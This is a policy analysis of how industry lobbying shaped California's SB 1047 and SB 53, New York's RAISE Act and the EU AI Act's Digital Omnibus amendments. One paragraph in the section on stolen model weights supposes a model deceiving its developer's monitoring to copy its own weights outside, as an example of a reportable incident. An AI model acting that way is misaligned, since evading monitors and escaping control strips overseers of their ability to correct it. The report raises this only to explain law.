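Zeff's report described the changes as weakening the bill because they gave the state less power to hold AI companies to account. Russell Wald of Stanford University's AI institute, who opposed the bill, called the amendments "more about optics than substance" in the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). He thought they appeased a couple of leading AI companies and did little for universities and open-source developers. The trade associations conceded that the amendments "touched on certain concerns",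 including perjury, but said most of their core objections remained.

In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Calvin defended each of the changes. He worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, so he had a reason to present them as improvements, but several of his explanations hold up. Because testing is iterative, developers often can't say before training which tests they will need, so it made sense to require the details before release instead. Removing the perjury penalty changed little, because an executive who lied in a signed statement would still have broken existing law on false documents. The old rules could also have made every contractor working on a covered model run its own whistleblower program, when the developer's program would have been enough.

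The removal of penalties before harm weakened the bill rather than correcting a drafting error. Calvin said the change answered concerns about "premature enforcement". A company that skipped its protocol would have risked a fine only if the omission endangered someone. Its main risk would have been a court order, which Calvin said California judges grant only when the threatened injury is irreparable.

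The amendments also made the bill stricter in places. Companies would have had to publish redacted protocols and audit reports instead of sending them only to the state. Auditors would have faced binding rules, and civil penalties if they knowingly misrepresented their findings. The amended bill lost much of its power to punish a careless company early, but it would have let outsiders see more of what the company was doing.

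### The veto

The Senate gave the bill its final approval on August 29 by 29 votes to 9, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. Newsom vetoed it on September 29. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) wrote that he highlighted concerns about which models the bill covered. The August amendments did not change the main test for coverage, which used starting thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million that Anthropic had accepted.

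Newsom's office told the Los Angeles Times in August that it did not typically comment on pending bills. In a statement his office published after the veto, Senator Scott Wiener said he would have welcomed the governor's criticisms "when there was time to make changes to the bill". He also thought the criticisms contradicted each other, since Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough.

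Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which was the result OpenAI wanted, though it had requested no edits. The veto also meant that the half of Anthropic's edits that made it into the bill never became law. Trade associations and eight Democratic members of Congress from California had also urged a veto, so the outcome doesn't show that OpenAI's letter was decisive. Newsom then convened experts to propose a framework for regulating the most advanced models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), and the next year Wiener carried a successor bill, SB 53.

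## How did California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act end up so alike?

New York's RAISE Act resembles California's SB 53 because Governor Kathy Hochul replaced the text New York's legislators had passed with California's. Legislators then won back a few stricter terms. Three months before Hochul's change, California lawmakers had cut many of SB 53's requirements to satisfy its opponents, so concessions made to companies in Sacramento ended up in New York's law. Hochul's reasons for choosing California's text are much less certain.

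### What SB 53 lost before it passed

SB 53 was Senator Scott Wiener's successor to SB 1047. The experts Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047 reported in June 2025, and they favored company disclosure, incident reporting and independent evaluation. SB 53 therefore required the largest AI developers to publish a safety plan, follow it and report serious incidents, but it set no standard the plan had to meet.

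The Senate passed SB 53 by 37 votes to 0 in May 2025, and most of the cuts came in late summer. According to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, an Assembly committee weakened the bill on August 29, and by September 5 legislators had weakened it again with dozens of deletions and additions. Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, said the changes came from discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Wiener said on September 17 that he could not recall many of the details.

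Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed 13 ways in which legislators had narrowed the bill since the committee first approved it, and gave the reason as "To address opposition concerns". The most important were these:

- **Audits:** Legislators dropped the independent audits that would have started in 2030.
- **Fines:** The maximum fell from $10 million to $1 million per violation.
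- **Whistleblowers:** Contractors lost their protection, which left out many outside testers and auditors.
- **Incidents:** Several kinds of incident became reportable only if they caused harm.
- **Coverage:** The full duties now began at $500 million in yearly revenue instead of $100 million.
- **Updates:** The attorney general lost the power to change which developers the bill covered. The state's technology department could only recommend changes to the Legislature.

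At least one change made the bill broader. An earlier version defined a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and the final text lowered the casualty threshold to 50 deaths or serious injuries.

The experts' report can't be the reason the audits were dropped, since committee staff pointed out that the audits fit the report's emphasis on independent evaluation.

### What companies had asked California for

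The staff attributed the cuts to the opposition as a group. Their register of positions doesn't include OpenAI, Google or Meta, so the official file doesn't show what changes any of them wanted. Dayen wrote that OpenAI and other large technology companies had input into weakening the bill, but he didn't say which edits were theirs.

The trade associations left a clearer record. The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet jointly opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it further. In their letter, they thanked him for "improvements made to the bill over the last several weeks" and asked for at least 60 days to fix a violation before any penalty, a more flexible deadline for reporting incidents, and no responsibility for models that unaffiliated parties had substantially modified. They also called a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error. Legislators made none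 of these changes before the final votes. A researcher who scored only this letter would give the associations a preference attainment of about zero, even though the staff's list suggests that the opposition had already won a great deal.

In the same letter, the associations opposed the revenue threshold under the heading "SB 53 should focus on model risk, not developer size". They cited DeepSeek, a Chinese company, as proof that small firms can build powerful models, and quoted the expert report, which had cautioned against thresholds based on company size. The argument was sound, and it also suited the associations' largest members, because a revenue threshold covers a company like Google but exempts a rich startup with few sales. Anthropic, by contrast, praised the bill for exempting smaller companies. The Chamber of Progress, another technology association, opposed SB 53 outright. Its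 letter, reprinted in an analysis by the California Senate Rules Committee (2025), objected to a $100 million threshold for computing costs that was not in the September 5 text.

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on September 8, three days after the second round of cuts. It said the bill would formalize what it and many rivals already did, and would remove the competitive incentive to scale back safety programs. It also said that the computing threshold might miss some powerful models, that developers should disclose more detail about their tests, and that regulators should be able to update the rules. Legislators had just removed the attorney general's power to make some of those updates. Anthropic's letter to the committee, as printed by committee staff, included none of these suggestions and conceded only that no major bill is perfect.

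SB 53 looks a lot like the plan that Anthropic had proposed for SB 1047 a year earlier, since it too relies on safety plans that companies write and publish themselves. It also gave developers 15 days to report an incident, a deadline that Anthropic had requested in 2024 and legislators had refused. But it left out half of Anthropic's plan, which was to let a poor safety plan count against a company in court after a catastrophe. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* explains that SB 53 dealt with disclosure and did not make companies liable for catastrophic harm. The resemblance is only modest evidence of Anthropic's influence, because the expert group had also recommended disclosure and Wiener needed a bill that Newsom would sign.

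The Assembly passed SB 53 by 45 to 7 on September 12, and the Senate accepted the amended text the next day by 29 to 8. Newsom signed it on September 29 and offered it as a blueprint for other states in his signing statement, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

### What New York's legislators passed

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, before California's late cuts. Its sponsors were Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes. Bores, who has a master's degree in machine learning and once worked at the software company Palantir, said he acted because AI companies were not living up to the safety commitments they had made to the White House in 2023.

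In Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, Bores recalled giving the leading AI companies a draft of the bill in 2024 and a second one that December, before he introduced it. Some responded in detail, but others sent nothing and later spent money to defeat it. He singled out Californian venture capital groups "who decided to not engage in real red lines back and forth".

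The RAISE Act, as passed, covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on the computing power to train advanced models. To include firms like DeepSeek, it also covered companies that used a large model to train a smaller one with similar abilities (knowledge distillation). A developer's safety plan had to contain protections that would "appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm". ASIS International, a security professionals' association, puts the threshold for critical harm at death or injury to at least 100 people or more than $1 billion in damage. Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act* (2025) notes that the act also barred developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of such harm. SB 53 had no such ban, so a developer in California could publish a worrying test result and release the model anyway.

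Of the 79 letters on the bill, 73 supported it, and 84% of New Yorkers backed it in polls, according to the San Francisco Public Press. The letters went to legislators, who passed the bill. The decision and most of the opposition's effort then shifted to the governor.

### The campaign aimed at the governor

NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, two technology associations, asked Governor Hochul to veto the RAISE Act. A veto request gives a governor no wording to adopt, and neither does advertising, which made up much of the remaining pressure.

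The most active group was the American Innovators Network, backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Transformer found that it had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 in New York that year. From June it also spent over $100,000 on digital ads against the RAISE Act and other state bills. Almost $60,000 went to Google ads on the RAISE Act, which Google showed more than 6 million times. Some of its Facebook ads supplied a form letter to send to the governor's office, so the number of letters from voters would partly reflect the group's spending.

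Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), had far more money. Backers including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had given it more than $100 million. Its main target in New York was Bores, who was running for Congress. An affiliate released its first attack ad against him in the second week of December, while Hochul was deciding what to do with his bill.

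Both sides also raised money for Hochul, who faced reelection in November 2026. Bores co-hosted an October event that raised nearly $250,000 from AI experts, engineers and others. The investor Ron Conway, a backer of Leading the Future, and Tech:NYC, the city's technology association, held fundraisers too. Sources suggested to Dayen that Hochul had kept the bill on her desk for months to collect as much as possible from each side, but that is speculation about her motives.

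### The redline and ten days of bargaining

On December 9, 2025, Hochul sent legislators a redline that replaced the entire text of the RAISE Act with SB 53, almost word for word. Lapowsky's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an...* first reported this, citing two people who had read the document, and Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* soon reported the same.

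Hochul's proposal replaced the training-cost threshold with one of $500 million in revenue, lengthened the reporting deadline from 72 hours to 15 days and capped fines at $1 million. It dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models and the clause on distillation. One of Lapowsky's sources summed up the governor's message as "Take it or leave it". Under New York's rules, a bill dies if the governor has not acted on it by the end of the year, so legislators risked getting no law if they rejected her weaker version.

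The sponsors got some of their bill back, but not the training-cost threshold or the release ban. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), the agreement of December 19 restored the 72-hour deadline and required a report as soon as a company reasonably believed that an incident had occurred. A developer would have to describe "in detail" how it "handles" risks, where SB 53 asks only how it "approaches" them. Fines for repeat violations could reach $3 million. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by developers, would oversee the law.

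Gounardes and Bores presented the result as a victory. In their press release, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate, 2025), they said the law "increases fines to $3 million dollars for repeat violations". That is more than California's $1 million but less than the $30 million in the bill they had passed in June.

### The amendment that became law

Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19 on the condition that legislators would rewrite it. Lawmakers introduced the chapter amendment on January 6, 2026, the second chamber passed it on March 11, and Hochul signed it on March 27 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). The rewritten act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

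The original act was due to take effect on March 19, 90 days after Hochul signed it, so New York apparently had the stricter law in force for eight days before the amendment replaced it and postponed everything to 2027.

The table compares the RAISE Act as it passed in June 2025, SB 53 as Newsom signed it, and the final wording of the RAISE Act's chapter amendment, which the New York State Senate has published.

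| Provision | RAISE Act as passed | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | Developers that spent over $100 million on training | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Same as SB 53 |
| Models distilled from larger ones | Covered | No special rule | No special rule |
| Size of catastrophe | 100 or more people, or over $1 billion | More than 50 people, or over $1 billion | Same as SB 53 |
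| Releasing a model with unreasonable risk | Banned | Allowed | Allowed |
| What triggers an incident report | Harm, or evidence of increased risk | Mostly actual harm | Mostly actual harm |
| Deadline for the report | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine, first violation | $10 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum fine, later violations | $30 million | $1 million | $3 million |
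| New rules | No new office | State can only recommend new coverage | New office can write rules |

The lower number of victims is the one row where copying California made New York's law stricter than the bill legislators had passed.

The change of threshold matters most for startups that raise money long before they earn any. A company that spends $300 million on training one advanced model and has $20 million in revenue would have needed a full safety plan under the passed act. Under the amended act, it must still publish basic facts about the model and report critical incidents within 72 hours. But the amended act's main penalty clause, which lets the attorney general seek the fines in the table, applies only to companies above the revenue threshold, so the startup would not face those fines for ignoring its duties.

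New York added some requirements that California lacks. A large developer must file a statement with the new office and can owe $1,000 for each day the statement is missing. If the developer is privately held, the statement must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it. But the amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, while SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks.

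The new office opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), and large developers must register by January 1.

### How close the copy is

The San Francisco Public Press estimated that the provisions New York took from SB 53 match California's text by about 95%. That figure covers only the borrowed provisions, not the whole New York law, and the outlet didn't explain in its article how it made the comparison. Still, a side-by-side reading shows that one text came from the other. Both exclude risks from information that is already public, exempt "lawful activity of the federal government", and define a critical safety incident in the same four parts. New York's list of AI's benefits even has "wildfire forecasting and prevention" near the top, a priority more natural for California.

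Some of these shared passages date from SB 53's last weeks. The staff's list of concessions to the opposition included the exemptions for public information and federal activity, and the rule that counts some incidents only if they cause harm. Opponents of the California bill therefore weakened the New York law too, even if they never wrote to New York officials about it.

A 95% match can also hide changes the sponsors won. The clause with "in detail" and "handles" scores about 86 out of 100 against California's on a character-by-character comparison. That is above the cutoff of 80 that Pham and colleagues used to identify copied sentences, so the clause would count as a copy even though it is one of those legislators had fought to change.

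### A stolen model under both definitions

The amendment's most important effect is to change when the state finds out about a danger. The theft of a model's weights, for example, hurts nobody in itself, but whoever has the weights can run the model outside the developer's control and retrain it to answer requests it used to refuse.

Suppose hackers copy the weights of a large developer's newest model, and the company's security team finds out on a Monday. The company's tests have shown that the model, without its safeguards, could help someone make a biological weapon.

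The act as passed listed theft of model weights as a possible safety incident. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a theft counted if it provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Given the company's test results, this theft would almost certainly qualify, and the company would have to report it to the state by Thursday morning. The developer of a less capable model could have argued that a theft did not raise the risk of critical harm, so the duty to report was not quite unconditional, although the San Francisco Public Press describes it that way.

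Under the amended act, the theft counts as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Nobody has been hurt, so the company doesn't have to report it to the state. The rule that requires a warning within 24 hours of an imminent danger doesn't apply either, because it covers only critical safety incidents.

If someone uses the stolen model eight months later to make a poison and three people fall ill, the theft becomes reportable. In New York, the company then has 72 hours from when it has good reason to believe that the theft and the illnesses are connected. In California, it would have 15 days from discovery. But the company can't see what the thieves do with their copy, so it may never make the connection. The 72-hour deadline that legislators won back therefore doesn't apply during the first eight months, when a warning could have been most useful.

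The result would differ if the model itself had deceived the company's monitoring systems to copy its weights to an outside server. The amended act covers a model that uses deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the behavior shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. That part of the definition doesn't require any injury. The claim in some accounts that the amended law covers only harm that has already happened is therefore slightly too strong, though it is correct for incidents caused by hackers.

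New York could close part of this gap without passing another law. The new office may consider additional reporting requirements if they would improve safety and transparency, and a requirement to report thefts of weights would be an obvious one to add. A developer must follow its own published plan for protecting unreleased weights. The attorney general can seek a fine if it doesn't, but only after somebody learns of the theft.

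Gounardes had seen this problem in California's bill and tried to avoid it. His communications director, Billy Richling, told the San Francisco Public Press that the sponsors had written the provision on stolen weights "to close a loophole". Undoing that provision took 12 lines of California's text.

### Why Hochul chose California's text

Hochul has given two reasons. When she signed the act, she said it created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states" while the federal government failed to act, according to Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. In her signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she said the bill as passed would have imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

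The wish for a common standard is plausible. The largest developers already had to comply with SB 53, and President Trump was preparing an executive order against state AI laws, partly on the grounds that they conflicted. Matching laws in two big states would have been a good answer to that complaint. The wish also explains why the shared text was California's, since SB 53 was already law and New York's bill could still be changed.

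Hochul's two reasons don't explain everything. If she only wanted to spare companies a second set of rules, she could have vetoed the bill. Lapowsky wrote that copying SB 53 would be largely redundant, except that New York's attorney general could also punish violations, and one source saw little difference between signing such a bill and vetoing it. The complaint about specificity is fair for the passed act's "unreasonable risk" standard, which a court would have had to interpret, but SB 53 avoids that problem by setting no safety standard. The two states still don't have the same rules, because developers have 15 days to report a safety incident in California and 72 hours in New York.

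Letters and private lobbying explain why the RAISE Act moved toward SB 53 better than they explain how far it moved. Axios reported that AI companies and startups had been urging Hochul to bring the bill closer to SB 53, and a Tech:NYC representative told The New York Times that her organization wanted the same. The redline did this, but Lapowsky's sources said that it went further than Tech:NYC had sought, and that in talks with legislators the association had preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording. Nobody has published a letter that asked Hochul to replace the entire text. With ten days left, she may simply have found it easier to use a finished law, which industry and a Democratic governor had already accepted, than to negotiate dozens of edits.

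The case that campaign money influenced the outcome rests mostly on timing and on what people near the talks believed. Gounardes said that he and Bores "felt a lot of pressure from the VC community" during the negotiations. One person who had read the redline told Lapowsky, "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her". An anonymous source's gut reaction is weak evidence, and the governor's spokesperson, Kristin Devoe, replied that "Campaign donations have no impact on government decisions". Supporters of the bill also gave generously, so the donations alone don't settle the matter. But only the opponents had a $100 million fund, so the threat of attack ads was one-sided. Hochul may have wanted to avoid becoming the fund's next target, and she would have been unlikely to say so.

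The sponsors' accounts are better evidence of what happened than of why. Bores said that he and Gounardes had "proved that SB 53 is not the ceiling on AI safety", and RAISE does go further than SB 53 on the deadline and the repeat fines. Gounardes was franker in January, when he said of the governor's insistence on California's approach, "We could not get them to see our point of view on ...". His account is credible because he gains nothing by admitting defeat.

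Hochul probably wanted one standard, and industry pressure probably made her more willing to give up the release ban and the early warnings to get it. The evidence doesn't show how much each mattered, and the two are hard to separate because industry also argued for one standard. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, called the combination of New York and California "a big step in the right direction", and Anthropic also welcomed the law.

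Hochul has since suggested going beyond California. When she announced the new office's first full-time employee in September 2026, she said the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch" for AI (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). SB 1047 had a similar requirement, which SB 53 left out.

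## How much of the EU's AI Act follows companies' papers?

The EU's AI Act follows companies' papers closely on several points. But lawmakers gave OpenAI duties it had not proposed, and in 2026 they refused to delete a rule that two trade associations wanted removed. Two episodes are documented well enough to check this. In 2022, while the Act was still a draft, OpenAI sent officials a seven-page paper. In 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening the finished law, and campaigners compared the proposal's text with what industry had asked for.

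The Act, which became law in 2024, bans a few uses of AI and puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Some are on a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring, lending and education, and others are part of products that EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. The company that makes a high-risk system has to manage its risks, check its training data, document how it works and allow for human oversight. Systems outside the category have few duties or none, so companies mostly asked for a narrower category or a later start.

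### What OpenAI asked for in 2022

OpenAI's paper became public because a TIME journalist requested it from the Commission under freedom-of-information rules. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) reports that the company sent it to Commission and Council officials in September 2022. Three OpenAI employees had met Commission officials that June and, according to the Commission's record of the meeting, were worried that more systems would count as high-risk by default. A Commission source told Perrigo that OpenAI "did not tell us what good regulation should look like". OpenAI said that policymakers had then asked for its comments.

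The first request concerned general-purpose systems, which can do many different tasks. In June 2022 France, then chairing the Council, had proposed exempting the provider of such a system if its instructions ruled out all high-risk uses, unless the provider had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". OpenAI objected that a company that studied misuse would have such reasons, while one that never looked would not. Its proposed wording would exempt a provider that ruled out high-risk uses, periodically assessed possible misuse and took reasonable steps against it.

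The objection was sound because the French draft did reward ignorance. But OpenAI's wording would also have protected OpenAI, which said it already took such measures. If an employer had broken OpenAI's rules by using GPT-3, then the company's main language model, to decide which job applicants to reject, the French text could have made OpenAI responsible for the full set of high-risk duties if it had reason to expect this use. Under OpenAI's wording, the company would have been exempt as long as it had done its checks and taken reasonable precautions.

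OpenAI's second request was to drop an amendment from a draft report by two European Parliament committees. The amendment would have classed as high-risk any system that produced text that "would falsely appear to a person to be human generated and authentic", or some kinds of realistic audio and video. OpenAI pointed out that GPT-3 and its image generator, DALL-E, could both do something like this, so the amendment might have made them high-risk regardless of how people used them. It suggested relying instead on the Act's rules about telling people when content comes from an AI, and mentioned watermarks as one way to do so.

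OpenAI also wanted to exempt some uses in employment and education that merely help a person. Its examples, according to Perrigo, were drafting job descriptions and drafting exam questions for a human to choose from.

A "substantial modification" to a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. OpenAI's last request was to exempt changes that make a system safer and aren't expected to harm anyone. If harm did appear, the provider would have to undo the change and get a new assessment before trying again.

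### What happened to the requests

The European Parliament adopted its version of the Act on June 14, 2023. Perrigo calls this the final text, but Parliament still had to negotiate with the Council, and the Act as passed in 2024 differs from it.

OpenAI mainly wanted the Act not to treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. Parliament dropped the earlier wording that suggested they were, and the final Act did not restore it. Under the final Act, a company that turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one takes over the provider's duties. The original provider must help with documentation and technical access, unless it has "clearly specified" that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. This exemption resembles the French one but omits the clause on misuse that OpenAI opposed. It also omits the periodic assessments that OpenAI had offered to make, though it now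 covers only the duty to help.

Parliament also left out the amendment on human-seeming content. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group, told Perrigo, "They got what they asked for." The final Act deals with such content through disclosure, as OpenAI had suggested, but it requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a way that machines can detect. Providers with systems on the market before August 2, 2026 had until December 2, 2026 to comply.

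The exemption for systems that assist people became Article 6(3) of the final Act. A system on the list of sensitive uses escapes the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". It must also meet at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already finished;
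- it looks for patterns in earlier human decisions without replacing them;
- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

A system that profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate them, is always high-risk.

Software that finds duplicates among an employer's 1,000 applications would therefore be exempt. Software that scored the applicants and marked 900 for rejection would not be, even if a manager formally approved each rejection, because scoring someone's suitability for a job is profiling. Article 6(3) is much narrower than Workday's "controlling factor" clause, which could have exempted the same employer. But it does cover the kind of help that OpenAI described. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital-rights group, reviewed OpenAI's paper for TIME and said that an exemption added to the draft after September 2022 "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI".

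The request on safety updates succeeded only in part. The final Act doesn't count a change as a substantial modification if the provider planned for it in the first assessment. That helps a company that expects to update its filters every month. An unforeseen urgent repair could still require a new assessment, even if it made the system safer.

### The duties OpenAI had not asked for

If the partial success on updates counts as half, OpenAI's preference attainment was 3.5 out of 4, or 88%. That figure overstates how friendly the Act is to the company, because it ignores any duties that OpenAI's paper never discussed.

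Parliament's 2023 text created a separate category for "foundation models", powerful systems trained on large amounts of data. Their providers would have had to assess risks, prevent illegal content and disclose the use of copyrighted training material. OpenAI told TIME that it supported the separate category, but its paper had suggested nothing like the copyright rule and had offered periodic assessments as a condition for exemption.

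*AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research note, explains that the final Act went further, adding a chapter on general-purpose models that the Commission's 2021 proposal had lacked. Providers of these models must document them, inform the companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, though some open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the starting threshold in California's SB 1047.

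OpenAI could hardly have commented on these duties in September 2022. It released ChatGPT on November 30 of that year, and *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) reports that the popularity of ChatGPT and similar systems surprised EU legislators in 2023. In May 2023 Sam Altman told reporters that he had "a lot" of criticisms of the Act and that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply. He later withdrew the warning, but OpenAI would have had little reason to make it if it had already got nearly everything it wanted.

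### Did the paper cause the changes?

OpenAI's paper is strong evidence of what the company asked for and when. It is much weaker evidence of who persuaded lawmakers, because others made similar arguments. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, and Google had both argued that the heaviest duties should fall on firms that apply AI to a high-risk use, not on those that build general-purpose systems. In October 2022 the US government warned the EU that imposing the Act's risk-management duties on all general-purpose providers would be "very burdensome, technically difficult and in some cases impossible", according to Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022).

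Parliament's committees drafted the amendment on human-seeming content and Parliament left it out, but Perrigo says that OpenAI sent its paper to the Commission and the Council. Members of Parliament may have received a copy or heard the same points in a meeting, but the documents TIME published don't show it. Members may also have noticed on their own that the amendment could cover almost any chatbot. Chander and Leufer compared the paper with the law as outside critics, so their comments don't count as confirmation from a drafter.

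OpenAI's paper probably reinforced arguments that larger companies and a friendly government were already making. Perrigo's reporting is more damaging to the company's public image, because Altman was touring the world calling for AI regulation while OpenAI's earlier requests to loosen the Act were still secret.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to several EU digital laws. One part would amend the AI Act, most of whose high-risk rules had not yet taken effect. Those rules were due to start on August 2, 2026 for sensitive uses and a year later for AI in products.

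The European Commission gave late preparation and cost as its main reasons for the changes. The Act's requirements are general, and technical standards are supposed to explain how to meet them. A provider that follows an approved standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. By late 2025 the standards were behind schedule, and several countries had not yet appointed the authorities that would enforce the rules. Without standards, each company would have had to work out for itself what counted as accurate or robust enough, and might have had to redo the work later. The Commission estimated that its changes could save €297 million to €433 million in administrative costs.

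The Commission did not carry out a full impact assessment, explaining that the changes were "technical in nature" and that there were no alternatives worth comparing. This is fair for some of the changes, but not all. For example, the Commission wanted to delete a duty to register certain systems in a public database, and one obvious alternative was to keep the register and shorten the form.

Companies had plenty of chances to comment. Public consultations in the spring of 2025 drew 718 responses, and a call for evidence between September 16 and October 14 drew another 513. The Commission also held many meetings with individual groups. It cited these consultations as a reason for the changes, so outside requests almost certainly influenced the package, but it is unclear whose requests did.

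### Industry's wording beside the Commission's

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, tried to answer that question. Their analysis, *how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026), sets passages from the Commission's proposal beside passages from industry papers. Most of the industry passages on the AI Act come from responses to the autumn call for evidence, including papers from CCIA, DigitalEurope and Dot Europe, trade associations whose members include large technology companies.

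The table shows the three AI Act changes they compared and adds what Parliament and the Council finally adopted in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

| Change | What industry had asked for | What the Commission proposed | What became law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registering systems that their providers consider exempt under Article 6(3) | DigitalEurope: "Abolish the mandatory registration of AI systems". Dot Europe: a provider that justifies its view "should not be required to register" | Delete the duty, which is in Article 49(2) | Duty kept, with a shorter form |
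| Start of the high-risk rules | DigitalEurope: "at least 12 months after relevant harmonised standards are published". CCIA: the same delay, counted from guidance, codes of practice or standards | 6 months (sensitive uses) or 12 months (products) after the Commission confirms that support is ready, and no later than December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 | December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, whether or not support is ready |
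| Using sensitive personal data to check for bias | Google: allow it "across all AI systems and general purpose AI models" | Allow it for all systems and models where "necessary and proportionate" | Allow it for all systems and models, but only where "strictly necessary" and for serious kinds of bias |

Article 6(3) lets a provider decide that its system is not high-risk. Parliament's 2023 text would have made the provider notify a national authority, which could object. In the final Act, the provider only had to write down its assessment and register the system in an EU database. The Commission later proposed dropping the registration too. Leufer called this "the biggest, most ridiculous loophole in the AI Act".

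The proposal matched Dot Europe's request almost exactly. DigitalEurope had asked for much more, the abolition of mandatory registration for all AI systems, including high-risk ones. Dot Europe and the Commission both wrote of systems that pose no significant risk "to the health, safety or fundamental rights" of people. A computer comparison would flag the phrase, but it is weak evidence of influence because both took it from Article 6(3).

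Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl also claimed that the deletion would remove "any possibility of public oversight" of a company's assessment. That overstates the effect, because the provider would still have had to document its assessment and give it to national authorities on request. But an authority would struggle to request the assessment of a system it didn't know about.

The Commission accepted industry's idea of delaying the rules by tying their start date to standards, but with a shorter wait for the sensitive uses and a final deadline. If the standards had appeared on March 1, 2027, and the Commission had confirmed the same day that enough support was available, the rules for hiring software would have started on September 1, 2027, under its proposal. Under DigitalEurope's wording, they could not have started before March 2028, and a further delay to the standards would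 have pushed that date back too.

Meta asked for more than either association. It wanted the EU to pause all implementation and enforcement of the Act while reforming it. The Commission did not propose that, and the bans on certain uses and the duties on general-purpose models already applied.

**Sensitive data.** EU law gives extra protection to data on matters such as ethnicity, health, sexuality and political beliefs, which makes it harder to test for bias. To find out whether hiring software rejects more applicants from one ethnic group, a tester needs to know the applicants' ethnicity or have a good substitute. The 2024 Act already let providers of high-risk systems use such data to test for bias under strict conditions. Google and the Information Technology Industry Council, a US trade association, asked to extend this permission to all AI systems, and the Commission agreed. Its proposal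 also covered companies that use a system, so an employer could check the hiring software it uses.

The campaigners presented this change under the heading "Using your sensitive data to train AI", which exaggerates it. Companies may use the data only to find and correct bias, and only if other data, including synthetic data, would not work. They may not pass the data on and must delete it afterwards. The campaigners' better argument is that statistical corrections for bias often don't work, so companies could collect more sensitive data without making their systems any fairer. They also point out that the company itself judges whether it needs the data.

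### What Parliament and the Council adopted

Parliament approved an amended version on June 16, 2026 (European Parliament press release, *AI Act*, 2026), and the Council followed on June 29 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). It took effect on July 27, six days before the first high-risk rules were due to start. That deadline probably made it hard for either institution to refuse some delay.

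Industry lost most of what it wanted on registration. The European Parliament and Council wrote that it "remains crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" to register systems that companies consider exempt. But they removed two items from the form, the list of countries where the system is available and the provider's short summary of its reasons. That summary was the most useful part of the form for a journalist or campaigner who wanted to challenge the exemption. The public can still see that a company considers its software exempt and which of the four conditions it relies on, but the company's reasons stay in its own files unless an authority asks for them.

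Industry got the longest delay the Commission had proposed, and it is now law: 16 months for the sensitive uses and 12 months for products. But the start dates don't depend on the standards being ready, as industry had wanted, so the rules will start then even if the standards are still missing.

The extra months can have effects that last for years, because the Act largely exempts systems already on sale when the rules start. A company can keep selling such a system without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Hiring software that first goes on sale in September 2027 would have had to comply from the beginning under the old date, but under the new one a private employer could use it for years without it meeting the requirements.

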